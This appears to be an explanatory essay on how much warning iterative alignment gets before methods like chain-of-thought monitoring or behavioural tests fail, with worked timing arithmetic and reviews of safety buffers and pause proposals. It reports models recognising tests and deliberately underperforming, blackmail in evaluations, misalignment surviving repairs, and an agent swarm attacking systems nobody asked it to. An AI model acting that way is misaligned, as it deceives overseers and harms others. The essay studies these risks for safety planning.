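# How much warning iterative alignment needs before an alignment method fails, and how much it gets

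## What is lead time, and why would alignment work need it?

In AI alignment, lead time is the interval between the first measurable sign that a safety technique is going to fail and the failure itself. Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as its developers intend. Developers today mostly do this by training a model, finding the ways it misbehaves, changing the training and testing again. This process helps only against failures that show signs in advance, and developers need enough lead time to fix or replace the technique while it still works. Otherwise, they will be relying on a technique that has stopped working, possibly without knowing it.

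### How developers build a model and correct it

Developers build modern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections as it makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained for any particular use.

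Post-training, the shorter stage that follows, needs less computing power but a lot of human labour. It shapes the model's behaviour and improves its skills through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may be based on human raters' preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Developers typically alternate post-training with tests until the model meets their specifications. As they go, they save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test separately or go back to.

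Developers often deploy a model internally, for use by people inside the company, before releasing it to customers or the public. After release they keep changing it, usually through more fine-tuning, because that avoids another pretraining run. A new version number can therefore mean either an update, which changes only the post-training, or a new model generation, which is built on a new pretraining run. The difference matters for repair because the next update can fix a fault in the post-training, but a fault that comes from the pretraining data or the network's design may have to wait for the next generation.

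Iterative alignment means improving alignment through repeated rounds of finding a failure, fixing it and testing again. The essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes this loop as the ordinary way of working in most technical fields, where it succeeds as long as people can see the problems. Anthropic's strategy essay *Putting up Bumpers* sets out the steps for AI. Developers fine-tune a base model and audit it at several points with many methods in parallel. When an audit finds a warning sign, they look for the approximate cause, rewind the fine-tuning as far as needed and try again. They repeat this until the warning signs stop, or until the attempts keep failing in the same way and they have to change the plan. They continue to monitor the model after deployment.

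A harmless case from OpenAI shows what a round looks like. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly familiar in tone. Staff who checked its verbal habits found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT, which did not look especially alarming at the time. Mentions of such creatures rose further with GPT-5.4, and a new investigation pointed to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". A reward signal meant to encourage the personality's playful style had tended to score answers with goblins or gremlins above answers without them, and the habit had then spread to conversations where nobody had chosen the personality. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward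 signal and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause and had the same habit, so OpenAI had to restrain it with a written instruction in Codex, its coding tool.

About four months passed between the first measurement and the withdrawal of the personality, and one model did not get the proper fix. This did no harm when the problem was goblins, but it might have if the problem had been a tendency to conceal mistakes.

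### Why an alignment method can stop working

The goblins were also easy to see. Most alignment methods, meaning techniques for making a model behave as intended or for checking that it does, assume that people can observe and judge what the model is doing. Training on human ratings, behavioural testing and chain-of-thought monitoring all make that assumption in some form, and it may become less reliable for each of them as models become more capable.

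In training on human ratings, people score or compare a model's answers, and the reward follows their judgement. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that the difficulty comes from losing access to ground truth. People who can read a transcript and tell whether it is problematic can use that judgement to improve the method. But a system smarter than its overseers may produce work too complex for them to follow, with flaws too subtle for them to catch. They can still rate that work, but training will then reward whatever looks right to them. Researchers call the search for ways around this problem scalable oversight. Anthropic expects existing methods to become less adequate once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning.

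A behavioural test puts the model in a situation and records what it does. One type, the honeypot, gives the model what looks like a chance to do harm unobserved. Test results are informative about real use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. Developers cannot assume this if the model has evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it became more common during 2025 for models to distinguish tests from real deployment. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe how a misaligned system might recognise a test of its hacking ability and deliberately do badly, leading the developer to install weaker security than necessary. They add that a honeypot can reveal misalignment but can never give robust evidence of alignment.

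Recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a monitor, usually another automated system, checks this text for signs of bad intent or cheating. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons why this can work. First, the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models, has to use the written text as working memory for any sufficiently long series of steps, so on hard tasks some of the real reasoning must appear there. Second, models often write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, even though they don't need to.

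The text is useful to a monitor if a person can follow it and if it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) calls these conditions legibility and coverage. It found both high in several leading models on difficult benchmarks, though its measure does not test whether a model could evade a monitor on purpose. Korbak and colleagues list ways either condition might fail. Heavier reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results could let the text drift away from readable English. Training that rewards reasoning for its style or inoffensiveness could make the text a less faithful record of how the model reasons. Some experimental designs carry out long reasoning in the network's internal states, so a model might not have to write anything down.

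These methods are not independent, because developers can discover that a model has recognised a test by reading its reasoning. Losing readable reasoning would therefore also make behavioural tests harder to interpret. Iteration can also make audits less reliable. Whenever developers catch a warning sign, adjust the training and run it again, they select a little for models that trigger no warning, either because the models are sound or because their flaws escape the audits. Anthropic thinks it plausible that with many good and varied audits, developers could repeat this process thousands of times without much harm, but that with only two or three audits, a handful of rounds could make them unreliable.

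### The timeline and the basic condition

The failure point of a method is the capability level at which it stops giving reliable results. A precursor capability is a weaker or partial ability that can be measured now and that researchers expect to appear before the ability that defeats the method. For chain-of-thought monitoring, a precursor might be solving moderately hard problems without written reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure. For behavioural tests, it might be recognising crude tests while still being fooled by realistic ones. For human ratings, it might be making errors that a single rater misses but a team with more time still catches.

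*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) places precursors on a gradient on which each is causally connected to the next, up to the capability that could do serious harm. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) defines them as smaller components that a model must have to unlock the more advanced capability. Where this definition holds, a precursor cannot appear after the capability that requires it. There is no such guarantee for an ability that has only tended to appear earlier. Even a necessary component may appear only just before the full capability.

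Available lead time and response time both start when evaluators could first measure the precursor. Available lead time ends at the failure point. Response time is how long developers need to detect the precursor, diagnose it, build a fix, check it and deploy it. The dates below are invented and describe a case in which chain-of-thought monitoring is about to fail.

| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A suitable test could now show models solving short problems without written reasoning |
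| 2 | The developer runs such a test and notices (detection) |
| 4 | Researchers trace the change to a part of the training (diagnosis) |
| 6 | They have a revised training method (fix) |
| 7 | Experiments confirm that the written reasoning is again complete (check) |
| 8 | The fix reaches the models in use (deployment): response time is 8 months |
| 12 | Models reach the level at which the unrepaired method fails: available lead time is 12 months |

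Iterative alignment can work only if available lead time exceeds response time. In the example, it does so by four months. If the failure point came at month 6 instead, the developer would have an unchecked fix and a monitor that had already become unreliable. Enough lead time does not guarantee success, because the fix must also keep working in the more capable models that come next.

Infrequent testing uses up lead time just as slow research does, so the first two months in the table count even though nobody was yet working on the problem. The deadline can also come before public release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that when the risk is misuse by outsiders, a developer can discover a dangerous ability after training and not deploy the model. But a powerful misaligned model could cause harm during training or internal use, and a fix that arrives between internal deployment and release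 would be too late to prevent that.

Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that there will reliably be a gap between a precursor capability and the dangerous one. The gap may be smaller than evaluators expect, so that the dangerous capability appears before the next scheduled evaluation. Or one improvement may produce both capabilities at once, leaving no lead time. Capabilities can also improve suddenly without a new model. In one published benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software vulnerabilities, but with better supporting software it exploited 71% on a single attempt. Developers try to guard against such surprises with a safety buffer, the margin between the capability level that triggers an alarm in an evaluation and the level they think is dangerous. The early safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed such a buffer explicitly. A buffer protects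 only to the extent that the evaluation measures what the model can really do.

### Months, generations and capability

People measure lead time in several units, including calendar months and model generations, and switching between them causes much confusion. Calendar months are a good unit for response time, because diagnosis and experiments take people and machines days or weeks. Model generations are useful for measuring when a fix can take effect. A developer that discovers a fault in its pretraining data a week after a run has begun must either abandon the run or wait for the next one, even if it understood the fault quickly.

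Capability gained is the natural unit for the gap between a precursor and a failure point, since both are levels of ability. One measure of capability is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal amounts mean roughly equal capability. The adjustment is necessary because dangerous capabilities could arise from better algorithms or post-training without any increase in raw compute, as Barnett and Thiergart note. Another measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

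Converting a capability gap into months requires a rate of progress. Suppose that a precursor shows up at a time horizon of one hour and the method fails at eight hours, a gap of three doublings. If the horizon doubles every seven months, a 2025 estimate that Bengio and colleagues cite for software tasks, the developer has 21 months. If it doubles every four months, the developer has 12. A response that takes 15 months would be ready six months early in the first case and three months late in the second, even though the warning came at the same level of capability.

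### Competitive lead

Some authors use "lead time" to mean the number of months by which one developer or country is ahead of the next, which is better called competitive lead. Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts strategies partly by how much competitive lead they assume. Plan B assumes one to three years, secured by the US government, and Plan C assumes the two to nine months that a leading company might have. In *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, rivals would overtake the leader within one to twelve months, and the leader uses most of that time to pause for safety work. Anthropic, writing on policy, hopes for an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) instead uses "lead-time" for the time a company may need to address severe risks before it deploys a model,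 which is much closer to response time.

Competitive lead depends on what rivals are doing, while available lead time depends on how abilities emerge and how fast the developer's own models improve. A company two years ahead of its rivals has no available lead time if its monitoring fails without a precursor. If a precursor appears early, even a company with no competitive lead may have plenty. A developer can add months between the precursor and the failure point by pausing capability growth, but its competitive lead limits how many it can add before a rival, perhaps without the fix, reaches the same capability.

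## How is the time needed worked out?

Response time is the sum of several delays, some of which repeat if a fix fails. To judge whether a working fix can be ready before the failure point, a developer needs to estimate how long one attempt takes, how many attempts the problem is likely to need, and how many months of capability growth separate the precursor from the failure.

### Detection

If a developer runs evaluations every three months, an ability that appears the day after an evaluation will go unnoticed until the next one. The worst-case detection delay is therefore the interval between evaluations, and the average delay is half of that. Both figures are correct only if the first evaluation after the ability appears detects it.

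Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how late evaluators notice that a system has crossed a danger threshold. They rank tests along a single scale of danger and give them a sensitivity, r, which is the rate at which the tests detect that a system has reached a given level. If r is the same at every level, the chance that evaluators have noticed the crossing is 1 − e^(−r·d), where d is how far the system has moved past the threshold, so the chance is zero at the moment of crossing. Suppose d counts doublings of the time horizon and r is 1 per doubling, an invented value. Evaluators then have a 63% chance of having noticed after one doubling and 86% after two. The average lag is one doubling, which is several months of progress, even if they test continuously. Tests three times as sensitive would cut the average lag to a third.

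A safety buffer is supposed to absorb the detection delay, but under two early company policies the delay could use up most or all of it. The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, or about 2.6 doublings. If a model fell just short of the trigger at one evaluation, its effective compute could double twice before the next, leaving less than a quarter of the buffer for a repair. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* aimed for a sixfold interval between evaluations and a sixfold buffer, which in the worst case leaves no buffer for a repair. Neither company relied on finishing a repair inside the buffer. Anthropic committed to pause training if its protections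 were not ready, and Google planned to put development or deployment on hold, or to add further safeguards such as more precise evaluations.

Some developers also test when they notice that a model has improved. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues against relying on this to set the schedule, because by the time anyone notices a jump, it may already exceed what the available protections can handle.

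More frequent testing shortens the delay only if the alarm can go off before the trouble starts. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested an alarm meant to predict emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave in unrelated ways. The danger line was a misbehaviour rate of 6%. In the 24 test runs where the alarm went off and the model crossed that line, the alarm came early in four, late in four and at the same checkpoint as the crossing in the other 16, so the median warning was zero training steps. Even a developer who checked those models constantly would usually have learned of the problem only as it arrived. Those were short fine-tuning runs, though, and a capability that grows over several model generations may behave differently.

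### Diagnosis and repair

Diagnosis begins with ruling out a false alarm. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would check whether the evaluation had been too conservative or the model really was close to the next level of risk. If the evaluation had been too conservative, the company would write a new one before continuing training, so even a false alarm takes time. If the alarm is real, researchers have to find the cause, as OpenAI did when it traced the goblins to one reward signal.

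How long a fix takes depends mainly on which stage of the model's production it has to change. Measures outside the model are the fastest. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer that updates its filters and its assistant every 24 hours to resist newly found jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's refusals, and in an extreme case restricts access to the model. They assume that the developer can bring risk back down within one month of seeing it rise, though they call the month an arbitrary stand-in for a developer's own conservative estimate. Measures like these can contain a problem, but a filter does not change a misaligned model's aims.

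Changes to post-training are the next fastest. Anthropic lists several that reduced agentic misalignment, meaning harmful choices by a model working on its own with software tools. Training on a small set of chats in which the model advises a user on an ethical dilemma brought the measured rate to zero, even though the test involved no user asking for advice. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its model to follow, along with stories of AIs behaving well, also reduced misalignment, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

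Some faults come from pretraining, and a developer may be unable to remove them fully afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths) from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option in 45% of test scenarios. When about 1% of the text consisted of invented documents in which AIs behave well, the rate fell to 9%. A gap remained after identical post-training, when the rates were 34% and 9% with a prompt asking the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

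A later result in the same paper is more useful for estimating response time. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last tenth of base-model training, so a developer could apply this kind of fix to an existing base model and try several versions without repeating the whole run. However, their models were far smaller than the leading ones, and the test was a choice between two written options. Timing may also matter differently for other faults. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), which used a 1.7-billion-parameter model, found that measures introduced in the middle of pretraining gave the best resistance to attack in ordinary use, while those present from the start worked better with a safety-oriented method of generating text. A fix that has to be present from the start requires a whole new run.

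To see how months convert into model generations, suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer starts a pretraining run every six months and that each run lasts three. The developer notices a fault at month 3, understands it at month 4 and has corrected training data at month 7. If a run starts then, the corrected base model is ready at month 10 and the finished model at month 11, after a month of post-training, checking and deployment. If a run started a few days earlier, the developer has to wait nearly six months for the next one and finishes close to month 17. Depending on the timing, one or two runs will have started with the fault still in the data.

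### Checking

Checking a fix means showing that the fault is gone, which is harder than showing that the model now passes the test that exposed it. In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, training on prompts very similar to the blackmail evaluation greatly reduced how often the model blackmailed, but did not improve its results on an assessment that the training had not targeted. A developer that ran only the blackmail evaluation would have deployed a fix that taught the model little beyond how to pass it.

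*Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a fault that is even harder to detect. The experimenters made OpenAI's GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The repaired model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard evaluation, but it still gave substantially misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the prompt included instructions resembling those in the original code training. Finding this took a test designed around the cause of the problem, so a poor diagnosis can also lead developers to miss a fault when they check the repair.

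The check's accuracy matters more when good fixes are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a check passes every fix that works and one in ten that don't. If half of all fixes work, about 9% of those that pass are bad. If only one in ten works, about 47% of those that pass are bad, so a developer who stops at the first fix that passes has only about a 53% chance of having solved the problem.

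### How many attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt produces a working fix. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. To have a chance c of at least one success, a developer needs ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) attempts, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. If p = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the formula gives 3.3, so the developer needs four attempts.

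| Chance that one attempt works | Attempts for 90% confidence | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much such an assumption can matter. If ten independent protections each fail with probability 0.1, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten. Their example concerns protections that work at the same time, but the same arithmetic applies to successive repairs, so with perfect correlation and p = 0.5, four attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

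Repairs could easily be correlated, because the same team often bases them on the same diagnosis and judges them with the same test. Suppose the diagnosis has a 75% chance of being right, and each fix has a two-thirds chance of working if the diagnosis is right and no chance if it is wrong. A single attempt still succeeds half the time. Four attempts succeed 74% of the time, whereas the formula for independent attempts gives 94%, and more attempts cannot raise the figure above 75% unless someone revises the diagnosis. Dependence can also help, since a failed repair may show researchers what to try next. If what they learn from the first attempt gives the second a 70% chance, two attempts succeed 85% of the time instead of 75%.

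### Turning a capability gap into months

The available lead time equals the doubling time of the chosen capability measure multiplied by log2(failure level / precursor level). The logarithm is the number of doublings between the two levels. The earlier example of a precursor at one hour and a failure at eight used this calculation.

The time horizon is the most common measure for this purpose. The seven-month doubling time in that example comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which the research organisation METR tested 11 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. Other estimates, for later models, are about four months and 89 days. The METR paper cautions that a horizon depends on the kind of task and on the skill of the people who are timed doing it. Progress on software tasks may be a poor guide to when a model will learn, for example, to recognise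 a test or to reason without writing anything down.

Both levels also have to refer to the same success rate. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the task length that a model completes 80% of the time may be only about a quarter of the length it completes 50% of the time. At that ratio, if a precursor appears at a 50% horizon of two hours and the method fails at an 80% horizon of 16 hours, the failure corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 64 hours. The gap is then five doublings, although a developer who compared two hours directly with 16 would count only three.

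The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that the time a task takes people is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, but the relationship has a marked kink for tasks of between two and 30 minutes. A doubling within that range may represent a different amount of progress from a doubling at several hours.

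### A worked example

The developer, its delays and the two capability levels in this example are invented. The developer runs evaluations every three months and takes one month to diagnose a problem, three to build a fix, and one to check and deploy it. In the worst case, the first attempt therefore ends at month 8. If it fails, the developer does not have to detect or diagnose the problem again, so each further attempt adds four months. Two attempts in sequence take up to 12 months, and four take up to 20.

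The precursor becomes measurable at a time horizon of two hours, and the alignment method fails three doublings later, at 16 hours. Each attempt has an independent 50% chance of working.

| Doubling time | Available lead time | Sequential attempts that fit | Chance of a working fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 4 | 94% |
| 4 months | 12 months | 2 | 75% |
| 89 days | about 9 months | 1 | 50% |

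In the middle row, the second attempt ends in the same month the method fails, so a one-week delay would leave the developer with one attempt and a 50% chance of success.

The example can also be worked backwards to find how early a precursor would have to appear. Four attempts take 20 months, which is five doublings if the time horizon doubles every four months. For a failure at a 16-hour horizon, the precursor would then have to be measurable at 30 minutes. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, the precursor would have to be measurable at about eight minutes. Few people would look for signs of failure in a model that weak, and both horizons fall in the range where the time-horizon scale has its kink.

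If the repair needs a new pretraining run, far fewer attempts fit. On the schedule described above, with a three-month run starting every six months, the developer gets one attempt instead of four at a seven-month doubling time. A second attempt would have to wait for the first model's results, then for another three months of building and for the next run, so it could not finish before month 23. At a four-month doubling time, even one attempt fits only if a run starts within a month of the data being ready, and at an 89-day doubling time none fits.

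### Running attempts in parallel

Four teams working in parallel, each on a different fix, would take eight months, the same as one team working on one fix, if the developer had enough staff and computing power. If the attempts were independent, the chance of success at an 89-day doubling time would rise from 50% to 94%. In the 12-month case, the developer could run two rounds of four attempts and raise the chance above 99%.

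These gains shrink when the teams share a diagnosis. If the diagnosis has a 75% chance of being correct, as above, one round of four teams succeeds 74% of the time, and a second round using the same diagnosis raises this only to 75%. A new diagnosis would help much more, but it adds a month, so the second round would end at month 13, a month after the method fails. With 21 months, there would be time for three rounds, each with its own diagnosis.

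*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) compares testing all candidate product designs at once, which is fast, with testing them in sequence, which needs fewer tests because each result guides the next. The best plan depends on the cost of a test relative to the cost of waiting for its result. If there are eight candidate designs and a round of waiting costs as much as one test, the best plan has three rounds, with a one-half chance of finding the right design in the first, a third in the second and a sixth in the last. If waiting costs ten times as much as a test, it is best to test all eight at once. Unreliable tests also favour testing in parallel, because each result gives less guidance for the next test.

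A developer close to a failure point loses a lot by waiting, which is a reason to try several fixes in parallel. Loch and colleagues assume that exactly one candidate fix is right, so each failed test improves the odds of the rest. But when several fixes rest on the same mistaken diagnosis, each failure should make the developer less confident in the others. Parallel attempts are therefore most useful when they rest on different explanations of the fault. Small-scale experiments make such attempts practical. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or less than a day on 1,000 of them. However, a fix that works in a small model may still fail in the large one.

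### Which inputs matter most

The table below starts from the example with a four-month doubling time, in which two sequential attempts fit and the chance of a working fix is 75%. Each row changes one input.

| Change | Attempts that fit | Chance of a working fix |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 7 months | 4 | 94% |
| Doubling time of 89 days | 1 | 50% |
| Method fails at 32 hours instead of 16 | 3 | 88% |
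| Method fails at 8 hours | 1 | 50% |
| Fix takes 1.5 months to build instead of 3 | 3 | 88% |
| Evaluations every month instead of every 3 | 2 | 75% |
| Each attempt works with probability 0.7 | 2 | 91% |
| Each attempt works with probability 0.3 | 2 | 51% |
| Fix needs a new pretraining run | 0 or 1 | at most 50% |

Monthly evaluations save two months here, which is not enough for another attempt, since each takes four. The extra time could still leave room for the second attempt if work ran late. When the lead time is barely long enough for one attempt, those two months could make the difference between one attempt and none. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by Barnett and Thiergart, accordingly treats the size of the gap and the frequency of evaluations as a single requirement.

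The time it takes to build a fix matters more, because the developer spends that time again on every attempt. AI assistance might reduce it, but might also shorten the doubling time. The chance that each attempt works matters about as much, and depends heavily on how good the diagnosis is.

The doubling time and the failure level have the largest effect among the inputs that a developer cannot change at will. Researchers can estimate the doubling time from past models, but nobody can measure the failure level of a method that has not yet failed. A developer loses one doubling time from its plan for each factor of two by which it overestimates that level. One doubling time is seven months, four months or 89 days, depending on the rate of progress.

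## What figures have been proposed or assumed?

Because the level at which an alignment method fails is unknown, developers and their critics choose a number of months on other grounds. Most published figures are for related quantities, such as how often a company should test its models or how much of its lead over rivals it can give up. Clymer and colleagues allowed one month for bringing misuse risk back down after it rises, but they called that figure arbitrary. The closest to direct estimates are two opinions about how long it will take to align very capable AI as a whole.

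### A year or two, or many years

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spend the time on alignment. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he writes, models were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers would have had little to study. Current models do show such failures, and researchers can learn from them. This argument supports slowing down now, but it would equally support a delay of six months or five years.

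The same essay contains another figure, which is closer to available lead time. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar misalignment could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. That would be 8 to 14 months after the July warning. An extra year or two would make it 20 to 38 months. Four attempts at a repair took 20 months in the worked example above, so even the low end would be just long enough for them. However, Amodei does not add these figures together himself, and he may have a different danger in mind when he writes of critical capability.

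Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that a year or two is far too short, and that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. Neither Lifland nor Amodei derives his figure from a list of tasks. They also disagree on how much risk is acceptable at the end of a slowdown, and on whether the United States can make the risk small without an agreement with China.

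The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives rough figures for what a shorter slowdown might achieve. In its example, full-speed development takes 1.5 years to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive work, and the chance of an irreversible AI takeover is 75%. Regulation that holds companies to a risk limit lowers that chance to around 40% while the US stays ahead of China, a condition that the group thinks limits the slowdown to about a year at most. The group says it is highly uncertain and offers the figures for illustration. They show how people who think alignment is hard can value an extra year greatly and also consider it far from enough.

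### Buffers in the safety frameworks

The safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind expressed their margins in effective compute, so converting them to months requires a growth rate. One can be derived from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the institute estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, and that this advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen times is four doublings, so one doubling of effective compute corresponds to about 3.25 months of progress. The conversion is rough because it is based on the companies' total compute and ignores the better algorithms that a larger research budget can produce.

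At that rate, Anthropic's original sixfold buffer equalled about 8.4 months of growth in effective compute. With evaluations at fourfold intervals, 6.5 of those months could pass before the next evaluation, leaving 1.9 months to diagnose the problem, build a fix and check it. Those steps took five months in the worked example. The table shows the results for faster and slower growth.

| Time for effective compute to double | Sixfold buffer | Left after a fourfold interval | Left after a three-month interval | Left after a six-month interval |
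|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.2 months | 1.2 months | 2.2 months | none |
| 3.25 months | 8.4 months | 1.9 months | 5.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 5 months | 12.9 months | 2.9 months | 9.9 months | 6.9 months |

The last two columns matter because Anthropic also tested models at regular intervals, at first every three months. If those evaluations detected the effects of both added compute and fine-tuning, a developer in the middle row would have 5.4 months left, barely enough for one attempt. A later version of the policy called for testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. With a six-month interval and the old sixfold buffer, the same developer would have 2.4 months left.

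Under Google DeepMind's first framework, no warning remains in the worst case at any growth rate. Under a later version, the company may test more often if the pace of progress makes its buffer inadequate. This is a sensible rule, but applying it requires an estimate of response time, because a buffer is adequate only if the necessary work fits inside it.

The table also assumes that effective compute grows smoothly, which describes the industry over several years fairly well but a single training run poorly. If a three-month run uses compute at a steady rate, with the alarm level at a sixth of the planned total and the danger level at the end, the model crosses the whole buffer in two and a half months. If one evaluation takes place just below the alarm level and the next at four times that compute, one month of the run remains after the second evaluation. The developer can stop its own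 run, so the short buffer is a serious problem mainly for a company unwilling to stop.

### Objections that the triggers come too late

Even an adequate buffer is of little use if the company tests at the wrong time. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticises concentrating safety tests just before public release, because a company's own use of a powerful model could already lead to misuse or harm from misalignment, and thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that define it. A developer that counts its response time from the pre-release evaluation may therefore already have been exposed for months to the failure it is testing for.

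The AI Futures Project makes a related objection to waiting for a milestone. It recommends aggressive slowing by roughly the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. But it warns that by the time people agree that AI has reached this point, it may already have passed more dangerous ones. The team's median estimates for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030. That spread is several times longer than any buffer in the table, so a plan that begins at the milestone might begin years earlier or later than its designers expect. The team disagrees about whether aggressive slowing would do good today, but all its members favour starting with moderate slowing.

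The mathematician Olle Häggström goes further and rejects slowing as a remedy. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car, not just slow down. The comparison is apt if the failure gives no usable warning, since slowing then only delays the failure. If a precursor does appear, speed matters a good deal. In the worked example, lengthening the doubling time from 89 days to seven months raised the number of attempts from one to four.

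### Waiting periods before a new model does AI research

In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model helps to build a better one, which then helps to build the next. The main part of the limit is a waiting period during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend the period substantially.

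Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. Under a rule that CNA reported on 30 November, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. According to Global News, he says that Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting to improve its successor. That is a reason to have some delay, but it doesn't explain why the delay should be 14 days.

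Häggström calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that six more generations separate today's models from the point at which Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, so the 14-day waits add up to 84 days. He also assumes that no progress happens during the waits, which makes the total generous to Anthropic.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, drop that assumption. They ran the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could speed up its own development and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is modest because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest. Lifland gets similar results for earlier milestones. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months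 and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of wide distributions and assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. A 14-day wait would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Both analyses come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

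Gould and Bostock point out that these results imply the proposed waits would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Between 14 and 60 days, making the wait 10% longer lengthened the delay by about 8%. If that pattern continued, a year's delay would take a wait of about seven months, though this is a rough extrapolation from their two figures.

The AI Futures Project's proposal is in that range. It would let companies conduct AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which on the same extrapolation would delay superintelligence by about 15 months. The group describes nine months as its best guess and gives no calculation for choosing it over, say, six or twelve. The group wants the rule to lengthen the period of fastest progress and to delay when an AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself.

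The group also notes that the rule has more effect when progress is fast. The table shows the time horizon of the best model researchers could use under each wait, assuming that the newest model has a horizon of eight hours and progress is smooth.

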